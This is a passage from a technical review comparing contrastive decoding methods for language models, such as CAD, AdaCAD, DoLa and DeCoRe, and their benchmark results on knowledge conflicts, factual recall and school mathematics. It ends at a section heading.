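The results may also depend on the model. On Qwen3-32B, with the same coefficients, the method gained 8.1 points on counterfactual passages but lost 2.2 on ordinary ones. CAD gained 9.8 and lost 5.6.

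*Accept or Repair* includes two more model families, though only with single references. On OLMo-2-13B, the average of the counterfactual and ordinary scores was 68.6 with ordinary sampling, 60.1 with the passage removed from the reference prompt, 63.5 with it swapped, and 64.3 with the directive reversed. On Yi-1.5-9B, swapping the passage made almost no difference, but reversing the directive lowered the score from 67.9 to 56.1. A reference prompt and coefficient that work for one model family can therefore greatly lower scores in another.

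## Setting the coefficient at each token

A developer using CAD picks one α for a whole collection of documents. But some passages correct the model's errors, some introduce errors and some repeat information the model already has, and these cases call for different values of α. Several groups have therefore proposed rules that set a new α at every token, using only the probabilities from the two passes.

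### Three kinds of passage

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, TriState-Bench, that measures the three cases separately. It starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three wordings of the same question, a passage that states the right answer, and a passage that replaces it with a wrong answer of the same type. One false passage says that John Adams served as the first president of the United States from 1789 to 1797.

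Whether a passage corrects a model depends on how the model would answer without it, so the benchmark first tests each model with no passage. The model answers all three wordings, once greedily and then several times by sampling. A fact counts as known if the greedy answer is right for all three and the samples mostly agree, and as unknown if the model misses all three. The benchmark drops all other facts.

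Each model is then tested on 400 questions in each of three states. In the correction state, the fact is unknown and the passage is true. In the resistance state, the fact is known and the passage is false. In the agreement state, the fact is known and the passage is true.

These are the exact-match scores of Llama2-13B at fixed values of τ, the exponent that equals 1 + α in CAD:

| τ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
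|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no passage) | 0.00 | 94.25 | 94.25 |
| 0.25 | 11.75 | 62.75 | 94.25 |
| 0.5 | 38.50 | 29.25 | 93.75 |
| 0.75 | 71.50 | 11.25 | 94.00 |
| 1 (ordinary decoding) | 86.50 | 1.75 | 93.75 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 80.25 | 1.50 | 85.50 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 66.00 | 0.50 | 72.50 |

The best coefficient is 0 for a false passage, which means ignoring it, and 1 for a correcting passage. In the agreement state, any value up to 1 works about equally well. No fixed value works well in all three states, and values above 1 don't help in any of them, partly because of the length problems described earlier.

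### Measuring disagreement

AdaCAD, the method of Wang and colleagues, sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. This averages the distributions F and R into a third, M = (F + R)/2, and then averages their KL divergences from it:

α_t = ½ × (KL divergence of F from M) + ½ × (KL divergence of R from M)

The subscript t means the value changes at each token. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the two passes give identical distributions and 1 if no token has nonzero probability in both.

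In the three-candidate World Cup example, M gives "two", "three" and "several" probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and the divergence is 0.09. The answer doesn't flip until α reaches 0.12, so AdaCAD keeps the wrong answer. In the "1960" example, the divergence is 0.13 and the answer would flip only at an α of 0.22, so AdaCAD keeps the right answer.

AdaCAD therefore gives a larger α to the answer that needed no change. The divergence measures how much the passage changed the prediction, so it can be large even when the passage made the prediction worse.

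The rule sets a larger α when the conflict is stronger. Wang and colleagues ran Llama3-70B on NQ-Swap and on NQ-Synth, their control without conflicts. The largest α within each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth. On NQ-Swap, AdaCAD scored 62.8%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary decoding and 79.6% for CAD at α = 1. On NQ-Synth, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary decoding and 64.0% for CAD. AdaCAD thus avoided most of CAD's loss on NQ-Synth but gave up more than half of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap.

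On Llama3-8B, AdaCAD averaged 62.5% over six question sets, up from 60.4% with ordinary decoding. All of that improvement came from NQ-Swap. Over the other five sets, ordinary decoding averaged 62.9% and AdaCAD 62.6%. CAD averaged 59.2% on those five, even after Wang and colleagues tuned its α separately for each set. The tuned value was always 0.25 or 0.5, and ordinary decoding (α = 0) scored higher on all five.

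In longer outputs, the first few words are often generic, so the two passes hardly differ and α starts close to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore set a minimum α of 0.3 for summaries. With this minimum, AdaCAD raised Llama3-70B's AlignScore on CNN-DM from 91.4 to 95.0, while CAD with α = 0.5 scored 91.0.

### Measuring confidence

COIECD is meant to apply the contrast only to tokens involved in a conflict. In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reason that a passage consistent with a model's memory shouldn't be very surprising to the model. For each token, they take its surprise given the passage, −log F, and subtract the entropy of the prior, which is the average surprise of a token drawn from R. A softmax turns the results into a distribution, and a token counts as conflicting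 if its value is above an upper bound or below a lower one. At their setting of α = 1, a conflicting token gets CAD's score, F²/R, and any other token keeps its ordinary probability, F.

The entropy has no effect in this formula. It is the same number for every token at a given step, and subtracting one number from every input leaves a softmax unchanged. What remains is proportional to 1/F, so the bounds depend only on the full-context pass. With the published constant of 0.25, the lower bound works like this: if two or more tokens have over a quarter of the top token's probability, CAD adjusts those tokens. If only the top token does, it keeps its ordinary probability. (The upper bound affects only the least likely tokens in the vocabulary.)

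COIECD is therefore roughly CAD limited to steps where the model is uncertain about the next token when given the passage. If the model assigns high probability to a memorized answer despite the passage, the rule detects no conflict. This may be why COIECD gained little on NQ-Swap in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it raised Llama3-8B from 47.8% to 51.2% while CAD reached 77.9%.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals:

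- the Rényi divergence D, another measure of how far apart the passes are, which at their setting equals −2 log of the sum of √(F × R) over the vocabulary
- the entropy gap ΔH, the entropy of R minus the entropy of F, which is positive if the passage makes the model more certain
- the peakedness, which is the top token's probability minus the runner-up's in the full-context pass.

With their settings, and leaving out a constant of 0.00000001, their formulas simplify to

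τ_t = peakedness⁵ / (peakedness⁵ + e^(D + ΔH))

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so the formula only interpolates. A larger D makes τ smaller, so a strong conflict moves the weight away from the passage, although Khandelwal and colleagues write that it does the opposite. Peakedness can't exceed 1, so τ can be greater than one half only if ΔH is negative, meaning that the passage made the model less certain. In the World Cup example, the peakedness is 0.1 and τ is about 0.00001, so the document has almost no effect.

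### Returning to the prior

CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD (at its usual setting) never give the passage less weight than ordinary decoding does, so they can't recover an answer that a false passage has already overturned. Recovering it requires τ below 1.

No-Worse CAD can drop it to 0. Tao and Agrawal wanted to stop passages from spoiling answers that the model would have got right alone. Their decoder chooses among three options at each token:

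1. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.3, and the top token without the passage leads the runner-up by at least 0.30 in probability, it copies the no-passage logits.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, it uses ordinary decoding with the passage.
3. Otherwise, it uses a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

The third option applied to only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it barely changed the scores in a small test. So the method mostly switches between two ordinary predictions and rarely subtracts one from the other.

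The method cannot guarantee everything its name suggests. If the first condition holds at every token, greedy decoding reproduces the no-passage answer exactly, whether that answer is right or wrong. Tao and Agrawal tested a version with only the first condition. When they raised the divergence threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of right answers the model kept when given a passage restating them rose from 94.6% to 99.0%. But accuracy on questions where the model needed the passage fell from 90.2% to 45.5%.

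Exact match also exaggerates the method's benefit. On NQ with its own passages, No-Worse CAD beat ordinary decoding by 7 to 13 points on three instruction-tuned models. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers meant the right thing, the lead shrank to between 0.6 and 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from putting answers in the expected form. (The scores on misleading passages are hard to use. At the same thresholds, Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.0% in one table and 30.0% in another.)

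Adaptive Regime Routing, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, can move in either direction. It compares the highest probability in each pass and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence s, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

τ_t = 1 + s if the top full-context probability is higher, and 1 − s otherwise

The rule compares the model's top probability with the passage to its top probability without it. If the passage raises the top probability, the rule extrapolates like AdaCAD. Otherwise, it interpolates back towards the prior.

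All these rules must choose between or blend the passage and the model's memory, even when both are useless. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Hyuhng Joon Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds the option of declining to answer. Its method, contrastive decoding with abstention, estimates how relevant the memory and the passage each are to the question, favours the more relevant one, and abstains if neither is relevant. TriState-Bench leaves out questions on which the memory and the passage are both wrong, so it can't measure how much abstaining would help.

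### The two examples under every rule

The table below applies each rule to the World Cup and "1960" examples, assuming that the rest of the vocabulary has negligible probability. The right answers are "three" and "1960".

| Rule | World Cup setting | Answer | "1960" setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, α = 1 | τ = 2 | three | τ = 2 | not |
| AdaCAD | τ = 1.09 | two | τ = 1.13 | 1960 |
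| COIECD | CAD on both leading tokens | three | CAD on both leading tokens | not |
| CoCoA, printed formula | τ near 0 | two | τ near 0 | 1960 |
| No-Worse CAD | τ = 0 | two | τ = 0 | 1960 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | τ = 0.91 | two | τ = 0.87 | 1960 |

Every rule gets one answer right and the other wrong, because the probabilities in the two examples follow much the same pattern.

Adaptive Regime Routing's failure on the World Cup question doesn't depend on the exact numbers invented for the example. If two candidates share all the probability and the passage narrows the leader's lead, the top probability has to fall, so the gate always moves back towards the prior. With only two candidates, the method can therefore never correct the mistake that CAD was designed to fix.

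### Results on false passages

On TriState-Bench's false passages, ordinary decoding scored between 1.00 and 5.25 on the four base models. CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all scored below 3.5. Adaptive Regime Routing reached 15.75 to 33.25. Here are its exact-match scores next to those of ordinary decoding, which come first in each cell:

| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | NQ | TriviaQA |
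|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.50 → 75.00 | 4.50 → 33.25 | 64.75 → 76.75 | 31.61 → 36.37 | 54.40 → 56.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.25 → 88.00 | 5.25 → 22.50 | 82.75 → 82.00 | 39.25 → 36.90 | 56.45 → 57.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.50 → 85.75 | 1.00 → 15.75 | 86.00 → 88.25 | 60.35 → 48.38 | 39.15 → 44.90 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.50 → 84.25 | 1.75 → 17.00 | 93.75 → 93.75 | 46.54 → 43.43 | 59.00 → 58.95 |

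The gain on false passages is large compared with the other decoding methods but small compared with what the models knew, since they answered 72% to 94% of the same questions correctly without any passage. Even with routing, when given a false passage, Llama3-8B answered about two thirds of the questions incorrectly and Qwen2.5-7B more than four fifths.

Llama3-8B improved in every column, probably in part because its overlong answers got shorter. A fixed τ of 0.75 also raised its correction score, from 59.50 to 70.50.

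The other three models lost 2 to 4 points on correcting passages. For them, routing gives a net gain on the conflict cases only if more than about 13% to 20% of the conflicting passages are false. The chat version of Llama2-13B lost 17.8 points on correction and gained 10.5 on resistance, so routing helps it only if more than 60% of those passages are false.

The largest drop among the base models was on NQ, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.35 to 48.38. Its F1 also fell, from 70.9 to 61.2, which suggests that the drop isn't only due to the form of the answers. NQ's passages nearly always support the right answer, so there is little to gain from returning to the prior.

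These scores measure factuality rather than faithfulness to the document, so "Washington" counts as right even when the document says "Adams". Jiang and colleagues didn't test their method on NQ-Swap, which would penalise the behaviour that the resistance state encourages.

### Whether confidence is a guide to truth

The gate contains some information about which direction to choose. If it chose at random, routing would do no better than a fixed compromise between the passes. On Qwen2.5-7B, routing beat a fixed τ of 0.75 on both correction (85.75 vs. 73.00) and resistance (15.75 vs. 3.50). It also beat the fixed setting on both measures for the other three models.

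Choosing the direction also matters more than choosing the distance. With the divergence replaced by a constant 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 59.9 over the three states, compared with 63.3 for the full method and 54.8 for AdaCAD. Jiang and colleagues also tried signals that only detect a conflict. One of these, whether the two passes have different top tokens, was barely better than chance at distinguishing correction from resistance.

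But a model can be confident and wrong, especially when a passage plainly states a falsehood. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models a passage naming Lyon as the capital of France, all four switched from "Paris" to "Lyon" under ordinary decoding. Confidence in the first token also depends on wording. A model that is confident in the answer may still split its probability between "Paris", "The" and "It", which makes its prior look uncertain.

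TriState-Bench probably overstates how reliable a guide confidence is. It counts a fact as known only if the model answers correctly and consistently across samples and wordings, so the priors in the resistance state are confident by construction. It counts a fact as unknown if the model misses it, and those wrong answers may be scattered guesses. Removing the uncertain cases further widens the gap in confidence between known and unknown facts. Ordinary questions include correct memories with low confidence and wrong ones with high confidence, and the gate handles both badly.

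Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the gate doesn't account for the source's reliability or the consistency of the evidence. A better gate would probably need information from outside the two distributions, such as the passage's date, its publisher, or whether other documents agree with it.

### Why CAD's scores on NQ differ so much

Published results for CAD on ordinary NQ passages range from large gains to large losses. In 2023 Shi and colleagues found that it raised the scores of all six of their base models. Jiang and colleagues found that it cut Llama3-8B's score from 31.61 to 14.76. In November 2026 Lee and colleagues found an average loss of about 2 points across three sets of ordinary passages, one of them from NQ. All three results used α = 1, so the coefficient doesn't explain the disagreement.

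This is partly because the 2023 base models had more room to improve. Yuan and colleagues tested three kinds of model under the same conditions, again with α = 1. On NQ, CAD raised OPT-6.7B's score from 19.7% to 29.2%, left Llama2-13B's almost unchanged at 46.8%, and lowered FLAN-T5-3B's from 46.0% to 38.9%. OPT improved even on questions where the passage agreed with its memory, so CAD must have done more than resolve conflicts.

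Results disagree even for a single model, so model quality can't be the whole explanation. Three teams ran Llama2-13B on NQ with greedy decoding and α = 1. Ordinary decoding scored 44% to 47% in all three studies. Compared with that baseline, Yuan and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points, Wang and colleagues a loss of 6.4, and Jiang and colleagues a loss of 16.1. The last two teams each used about 3,200 short-answer questions from the same validation set, so different questions are an unlikely cause. The more likely causes are the prompts and the way each team extracted and scored the answers.

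Prompts matter because they can change how the passage affects the odds of stopping, and CAD exaggerates that effect. One result from Yuan and colleagues fits this explanation. CAD improved all three models by 1.6 to 5.6 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where answer length hardly matters.

Exact-match scoring can also hide errors that CAD introduces. In Tao and Agrawal's tests on NQ, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 35.2% by exact match both with and without CAD. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same outputs by meaning, the score was 79.2% without CAD and 65.7% with it. CAD apparently put some answers into the form that exact match requires but made others wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the exact-match score.

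Instruction tuning makes the losses smaller. In Wang and colleagues' results, CAD lowered the four base models' NQ scores by 6 to 22 points, but its effect on the instruction-tuned versions ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 3.7. Jiang and colleagues also found smaller losses after instruction tuning, though still 7 to 10 points for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered in full sentences, which exact match can't score. Lee and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and scored them by F1, and both choices should make the losses they measured smaller.

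Lowering α removes much of the loss. Lee and colleagues found a drop of only 0.1 points at α = 0.5. For Llama3-8B on NQ, Wang and colleagues measured 44.4% at α = 0.25, within 0.3 points of ordinary decoding. The 2023 gains are therefore weak evidence about current models, and CAD probably makes fewer answers factually wrong than the halving found by Jiang and colleagues suggests.

### Why CoCoA's scores differ

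The disagreement over CoCoA is harder to resolve. Khandelwal and colleagues report that it beat AdaCAD by up to 9.2 points on average over six question sets. That largest gain was on Llama3-8B, which scored 62.5% with AdaCAD and 71.7% with CoCoA. Over their five benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA scored 8.6 points below AdaCAD on the same model and almost 20 points below it on Mistral-7B.

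The two teams probably didn't run the same method. Jiang and colleagues report that CoCoA's public code adds an extra contrast to the printed formula and holds constant the weight that should adapt. Together these changes keep τ at 1.5, which makes the method equivalent to CAD with α = 0.5. Their Llama2-13B scores support this, since CoCoA and CAD with α = 0.5 match to two decimal places in all three states of TriState-Bench.

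For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, CoCoA did much worse than CAD at α = 0.5, so something else must have lowered those scores. One possible cause is a default setting that Tao and Agrawal found in the public code, which stops the model from ending its answer too early. On questions whose passage restates the answer, Ministral-3-8B scored 22.2% with this setting and 63.2% without it. With the setting off, CoCoA scored close to AdaCAD in their tests. Its average over seven question sets was 1.1 and 1.7 points lower on two Llama models and 0.1 points higher on Ministral.

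Neither the printed formula nor the public code explains CoCoA's original scores. The formula only interpolates, so it can't favour a passage's answer over a memorised one more strongly than ordinary decoding does, yet Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama3-8B from 47.8% to 79.2% on NQ-Swap. The public code could produce a gain like that, but CAD with a small α usually loses accuracy on ordinary passages. Wang and colleagues measured a fall from 85.7% to 79.6% on TriviaQA at α = 0.25, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues report a rise to 90.4%. No released version reproduces those figures, so the two independent tests are the better guide to what CoCoA does.

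## Factual answers without a passage

CAD needs a passage to remove, but a question like "What is the capital of Washington State?" comes without one, and deleting the question would leave nothing to answer. The reference pass therefore has to make weaker predictions from the same prompt, usually with part of the model disabled.

### Reading an answer from an earlier layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B. Each layer revises a list of numbers for every token, and a final output step turns the last layer's numbers into logits. Applying the output step to an earlier layer's numbers shows roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

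DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", uses such an early prediction as the reference. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, illustrate the idea with Washington's capital. "Seattle" is a likely answer at every depth, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher layers. For each new token, the decoder takes four steps:

1. It reads a prediction from every second layer in a chosen range, such as the upper half of the stack.
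2. It picks the layer whose prediction has the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last layer's.
3. It applies the plausibility filter to the last layer's prediction, with m = 0.1.
4. It scores each remaining token by the logarithm of its last-layer probability divided by its early-layer probability.

Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and the early layer gives them 0.50 and 0.02. The ratios are 1.2 and 15, so DoLa picks "Olympia". DoLa has no α to choose because its score is the ratio alone, as in the original contrastive decoding. The range of layers must still be chosen. Chuang and colleagues selected it on held-out questions, and the best range differed between benchmarks.

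### Masking heads and skipping layers

DeCoRe disables retrieval heads, which are attention heads that mostly copy. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) find the retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long text and counting how often each head helps to copy it out. The reference pass uses the full prompt, with the outputs of the highest-scoring heads set to zero.

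The rest is the CAD formula, with α set at each token to the entropy of the ordinary prediction. If that prediction puts all its probability on one token, α is zero and nothing changes. For the World Cup probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, α would be 0.94. The rule subtracts most where the ordinary prediction is most uncertain, whether or not its most likely token is correct.

DeCoRe, which masks attention heads that copy from the context, helps most when the answer is in the context, as expected. It raised Llama-3-8B's score on MemoTrap's altered proverbs from 65.9% to 74.1%. Gema and colleagues hoped it would also help with questions that come without a passage, since attention heads also carry information from the question to the answer.

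Reading predictions from an early layer causes problems in languages other than English. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, had Mistral-7B solve mathematics problems in Chinese and found that Chinese tokens appeared only in the last few layers' predictions. Earlier layers favoured English, so DoLa was partly contrasting two languages. Their reference pass instead skips about an eighth of the layers, in the lower half of the stack, and runs all the layers above.

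On school mathematics in eleven languages, Mistral-7B averaged 24.5% with ordinary decoding, 24.9% with DoLa and 29.2% with layer skipping. Llama-3-8B averaged 38.5%, 37.9% and 42.7% with the same three methods. These problems test reasoning, so the gains don't show that layer skipping helps a model recall facts.

### TruthfulQA and FACTOR

Most claims that these methods improve factuality rest on two benchmarks. One is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that you must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. In the multiple-choice version, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, rather than having the model write one. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is more probable than every false one, and MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers.

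FACTOR gives the model the start of a Wikipedia or news text and four continuations, one of which is factually correct. The model is right if it assigns that continuation the highest probability, so guessing would score 25%.

In 2023, Chuang and colleagues reported large MC2 gains for all four sizes of the first LLaMA, from 40.6 to 63.8 for the 7B model and from 46.9 to 64.6 for the 65B. MC1 rose from 25.6 to 32.2 for the 7B model but changed little for the others, falling slightly for the 33B. FACTOR scores rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

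In July 2026, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, ran DoLa again on old and newer models. These are some of their scores for ordinary decoding and then DoLa:

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 | 58.3 → 62.1 | 58.2 → 61.7 |
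| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.5 → 58.7 | 72.1 → 70.4 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 60.6 → 64.6 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 63.9 → 67.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5 → 34.3 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 56.5 → 61.6 | 68.9 → 69.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 42.6 → 3.0 | 52.4 → 40.4 | 67.7 → 46.5 |

DoLa still raises most of these scores, but it badly damages Gemma-2-2B on FACTOR. The same model's MC2 of 3.0, alongside a higher MC1, looks more like a scoring fault than a real collapse. Chuang and colleagues saw a similar failure on FACTOR with the small GPT-2 Medium, which fell from 41.0 to 22.2 on the news texts, worse than guessing. They suggested that small models know too little for their layers to differ usefully. That can't fully explain the Gemma-2-2B result, since Phi-2, which is about the same size, gained about 4 points on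 both kinds of text.

Sakai and colleagues propose choosing the early layer based on how the model distributes its attention. One version picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, another picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and a third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. The third raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 to 62.8, against 56.5 for DoLa, but its MC1 was lower, at 33.4. All three versions lowered Gemma-2-2B's FACTOR scores by 7 to 24 points. On most other models, their scores were close to DoLa's.

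### How a score can rise without new knowledge

TruthfulQA's false answers are things many people say, so they appear often in a model's training data. A method that penalises obvious answers will therefore do well on it, even if the method has no information about which answers are true. The same penalty causes errors on easy questions, where the obvious answer is right.

When Gema and colleagues subtracted the 8B model's predictions from those of Llama-3-70B, MC1 rose from 49.6 to 57.8, the largest gain of any method they tried. But scores fell by 1.9 to 3.9 points on all three of their sets of ordinary factual questions.

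The multiple-choice scoring method could also raise the score. Chuang and colleagues add up the adjusted scores of an answer's tokens, using −1,000 for each token that fails the plausibility filter. No other term is nearly that large, so an answer with one filtered token ranks below any answer with none. The ranking then depends mainly on how many tokens fail the filter, which uses only the last layer. A myth therefore benefits much less from being the most likely answer, as long as the true answer contains no very unlikely word.

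This probably explains much of the gain on TruthfulQA, because the choice of early layer hardly matters there. Chuang and colleagues tried replacing the early layer with the word embeddings, the numbers that enter the first layer. LLaMA-7B's MC1 score was 31.6 with the embeddings and 32.2 with the layers DoLa chose. Sakai and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a layer on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model's MC1 and MC2 scores varied by at most 0.1 points.

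Half of LLaMA-7B's MC2 gain in the original paper came from leaving out the softmax after the subtraction. MC2 rose from 40.6 to 52.2 with the softmax and to 63.8 without it. Chuang and colleagues left it out because the result was higher, but MC2 is supposed to compare probabilities, and the scores are no longer probabilities without the softmax.

The FACTOR results are better evidence that the reference can matter. When Chuang and colleagues picked the early layer at random, LLaMA-13B's score on news texts fell from 61.1 to 53.8, whereas letting DoLa choose the layer, with the same filter, raised it to 62.5.

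TruthfulQA also has a version in which the model writes its own answers, which a second model rates for truthfulness and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. DoLa lowered the share of LLaMA-33B's answers rated truthful from 62.5% to 56.4%, but raised the share rated informative from 69.0% to 92.4% and the share rated both from 31.7% to 49.1%. In the review of 116 works, Huang uses this case to show that truthfulness and informativeness need separate scores.

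The fall in truthfulness makes DoLa look worse than it was. The model declined to comment on 38.1% of questions with ordinary decoding and on 8.2% with DoLa. If all those refusals counted as truthful, the truthful share of its other answers rose from about 39% to 53%. DoLa corrected the signing date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776, but it also replaced "I have no comment" with a false claim about the effects of red shoes.

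### Free-form factual questions

Ordinary trivia questions are a better test of recall, because their wrong answers aren't chosen to be popular. Gema and colleagues asked such questions without any passage and scored the answers by exact match:

| Model | Decoding | TriviaQA | PopQA | NQ | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ordinary | 56.58 | 26.64 | 29.04 | 39.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | DoLa, lower layers | 56.63 | 26.58 | 29.15 | 39.05 |
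| Llama-3-8B | DeCoRe | 56.40 | 26.88 | 28.96 | 38.43 |
| Llama-3-70B | ordinary | 74.77 | 40.63 | 40.08 | 49.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | DoLa, lower layers | 74.74 | 40.65 | 40.08 | 49.45 |
| Llama-3-70B | DeCoRe | 74.76 | 40.58 | 40.45 | 53.98 |

Neither method changed any trivia score by as much as half a point. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that DeCoRe's gains are marginal here, and suggest that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in factual recall. DoLa with the upper layers was no better, and it lowered the 70B model's TriviaQA score by 0.8 points.

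Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found a simple reason why DoLa does so little on these models. They measured the early-layer predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The average entropy was 11.75, almost the same as the 11.76 of a uniform prediction over the model's vocabulary. Subtracting such a flat prediction rarely changes which token greedy decoding picks. DoLa's layer-selection step also did little, since it consistently picked the lowest layer in the range in their tests on TruthfulQA.

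PruneCD gets a sharper reference by skipping a few layers and running the rest, much as Zhu and colleagues do. It skips the layers whose removal most lowers the model's score on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Its reference shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's.

A better reference still barely improved recall. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on NQ, and the 3B and 1B models gained about a point or less on each. But on TruthfulQA's written answers, the 8B model's combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 37.3 to 79.0.

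Part of that increase comes from how the judges scored non-answers. With PruneCD, the model often answered "I have no comment" and then explained why it was uncertain, and the judges gave such replies full marks for both truth and informativeness. Yu and colleagues also tuned the strength of the subtraction for each benchmark. They used the equivalent of α between 0.11 and 0.43 for trivia, but for TruthfulQA their subtraction was at least as strong as scoring by the ratio alone, which no finite α reaches.

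### Whether late changes signal knowledge

DoLa is based on the idea that facts emerge in the later layers. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers. It had settled on words like "was" and words copied from the question by the middle layers. Chuang and colleagues then checked 3,250 news sentences. The prediction most unlike the last layer's came from the word embeddings for 76% of ordinary tokens, but for only 36% of names. Wang and colleagues repeat the premise that later layers hold more of the meaning in their 2026 survey.

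This evidence shows that models settle on names and dates in their late layers, but not that they settle on true names later than false ones. The sentences in the check didn't allow that comparison. Huang objects that a token's probability can grow from layer to layer because the model is retrieving a fact, following an instruction, or becoming more confident in a mistake.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared Mistral-7B's right and wrong answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions, using only answers given with at least 95% confidence. In both groups, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed near zero up to layer 26 of 32, then passed 4 logits within three layers. Some of this similarity is expected, because they selected both groups for high final confidence. But DoLa would have to tell such answers apart to correct the wrong ones.

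Huang and colleagues had little success using layer contrast to correct models' confident errors. They tried 24 settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. The best result they list for Mistral-7B corrected 22 errors but made 16 right answers wrong, a net gain of six. For Qwen3-8B, the best net gain was four.

They also ran DoLa itself on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it removed 27 of 324 confident errors and lost 2.9% of the correct answers. They attribute the small gain to the surge in the late layers, but the plausibility filter is a simpler explanation, since it usually leaves no alternative to such a confident token. Removing the filter wouldn't help much with obscure facts, because in Mistral-7B's confident errors on PopQA, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 42.

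The middle layers do contain some information about truth. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of the base Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Given one of each, it would rank the right one higher about 75% of the time at layer 16 and 81% at layer 31. But the classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers, while DoLa uses only the change in each token's probability between layers.

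## Reasoning with a smaller model as the reference

Contrastive decoding's reputation for improving reasoning comes largely from experiments that O'Brien and Lewis ran at Meta in 2023. Their experts were four base models from the first LLaMA family, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same architecture and training data. The reference pass is weak because its model is small, but it still receives the complete prompt. Except when testing these settings, they used α = 0.5 (β in the paper) and a filter threshold of m = 0.1 (α in the paper).

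### The gain on school mathematics

Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that each take several steps to solve. The prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their own steps before answering. These are the percentages of problems solved with greedy decoding:

| α | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert | 65B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
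| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

Every expert improved at α = 0.25 and α = 0.5. At α = 1, the 65B model fell 6.4 points below ordinary decoding, while the smaller experts kept part of their gain. O'Brien and Lewis say that a large coefficient does more harm when the expert and the amateur are further apart.

LLaMA-65B scored 57.7% on GSM8K, above the scores then published for GPT-3.5 (57.1%) and Google's much larger PaLM-540B (56.5%). These leads are fragile. The lead over GPT-3.5 is about eight of the 1,319 test problems, and 57.7% was the best score from several coefficients. The improvement over the same model's ordinary decoding is much more solid, at about 77 extra problems for α = 0.5.

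The gain also held with majority voting, which samples many solutions and picks the most common final answer. With 20 samples per problem, the 65B model scored 68.0% without the contrast and 74.0% with it. Voting alone added 17 points, about three times as much as the contrast alone, but it requires generating 20 solutions instead of one, while the small amateur adds only about 3% to the computation.

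### Where the contrast did nothing or did harm

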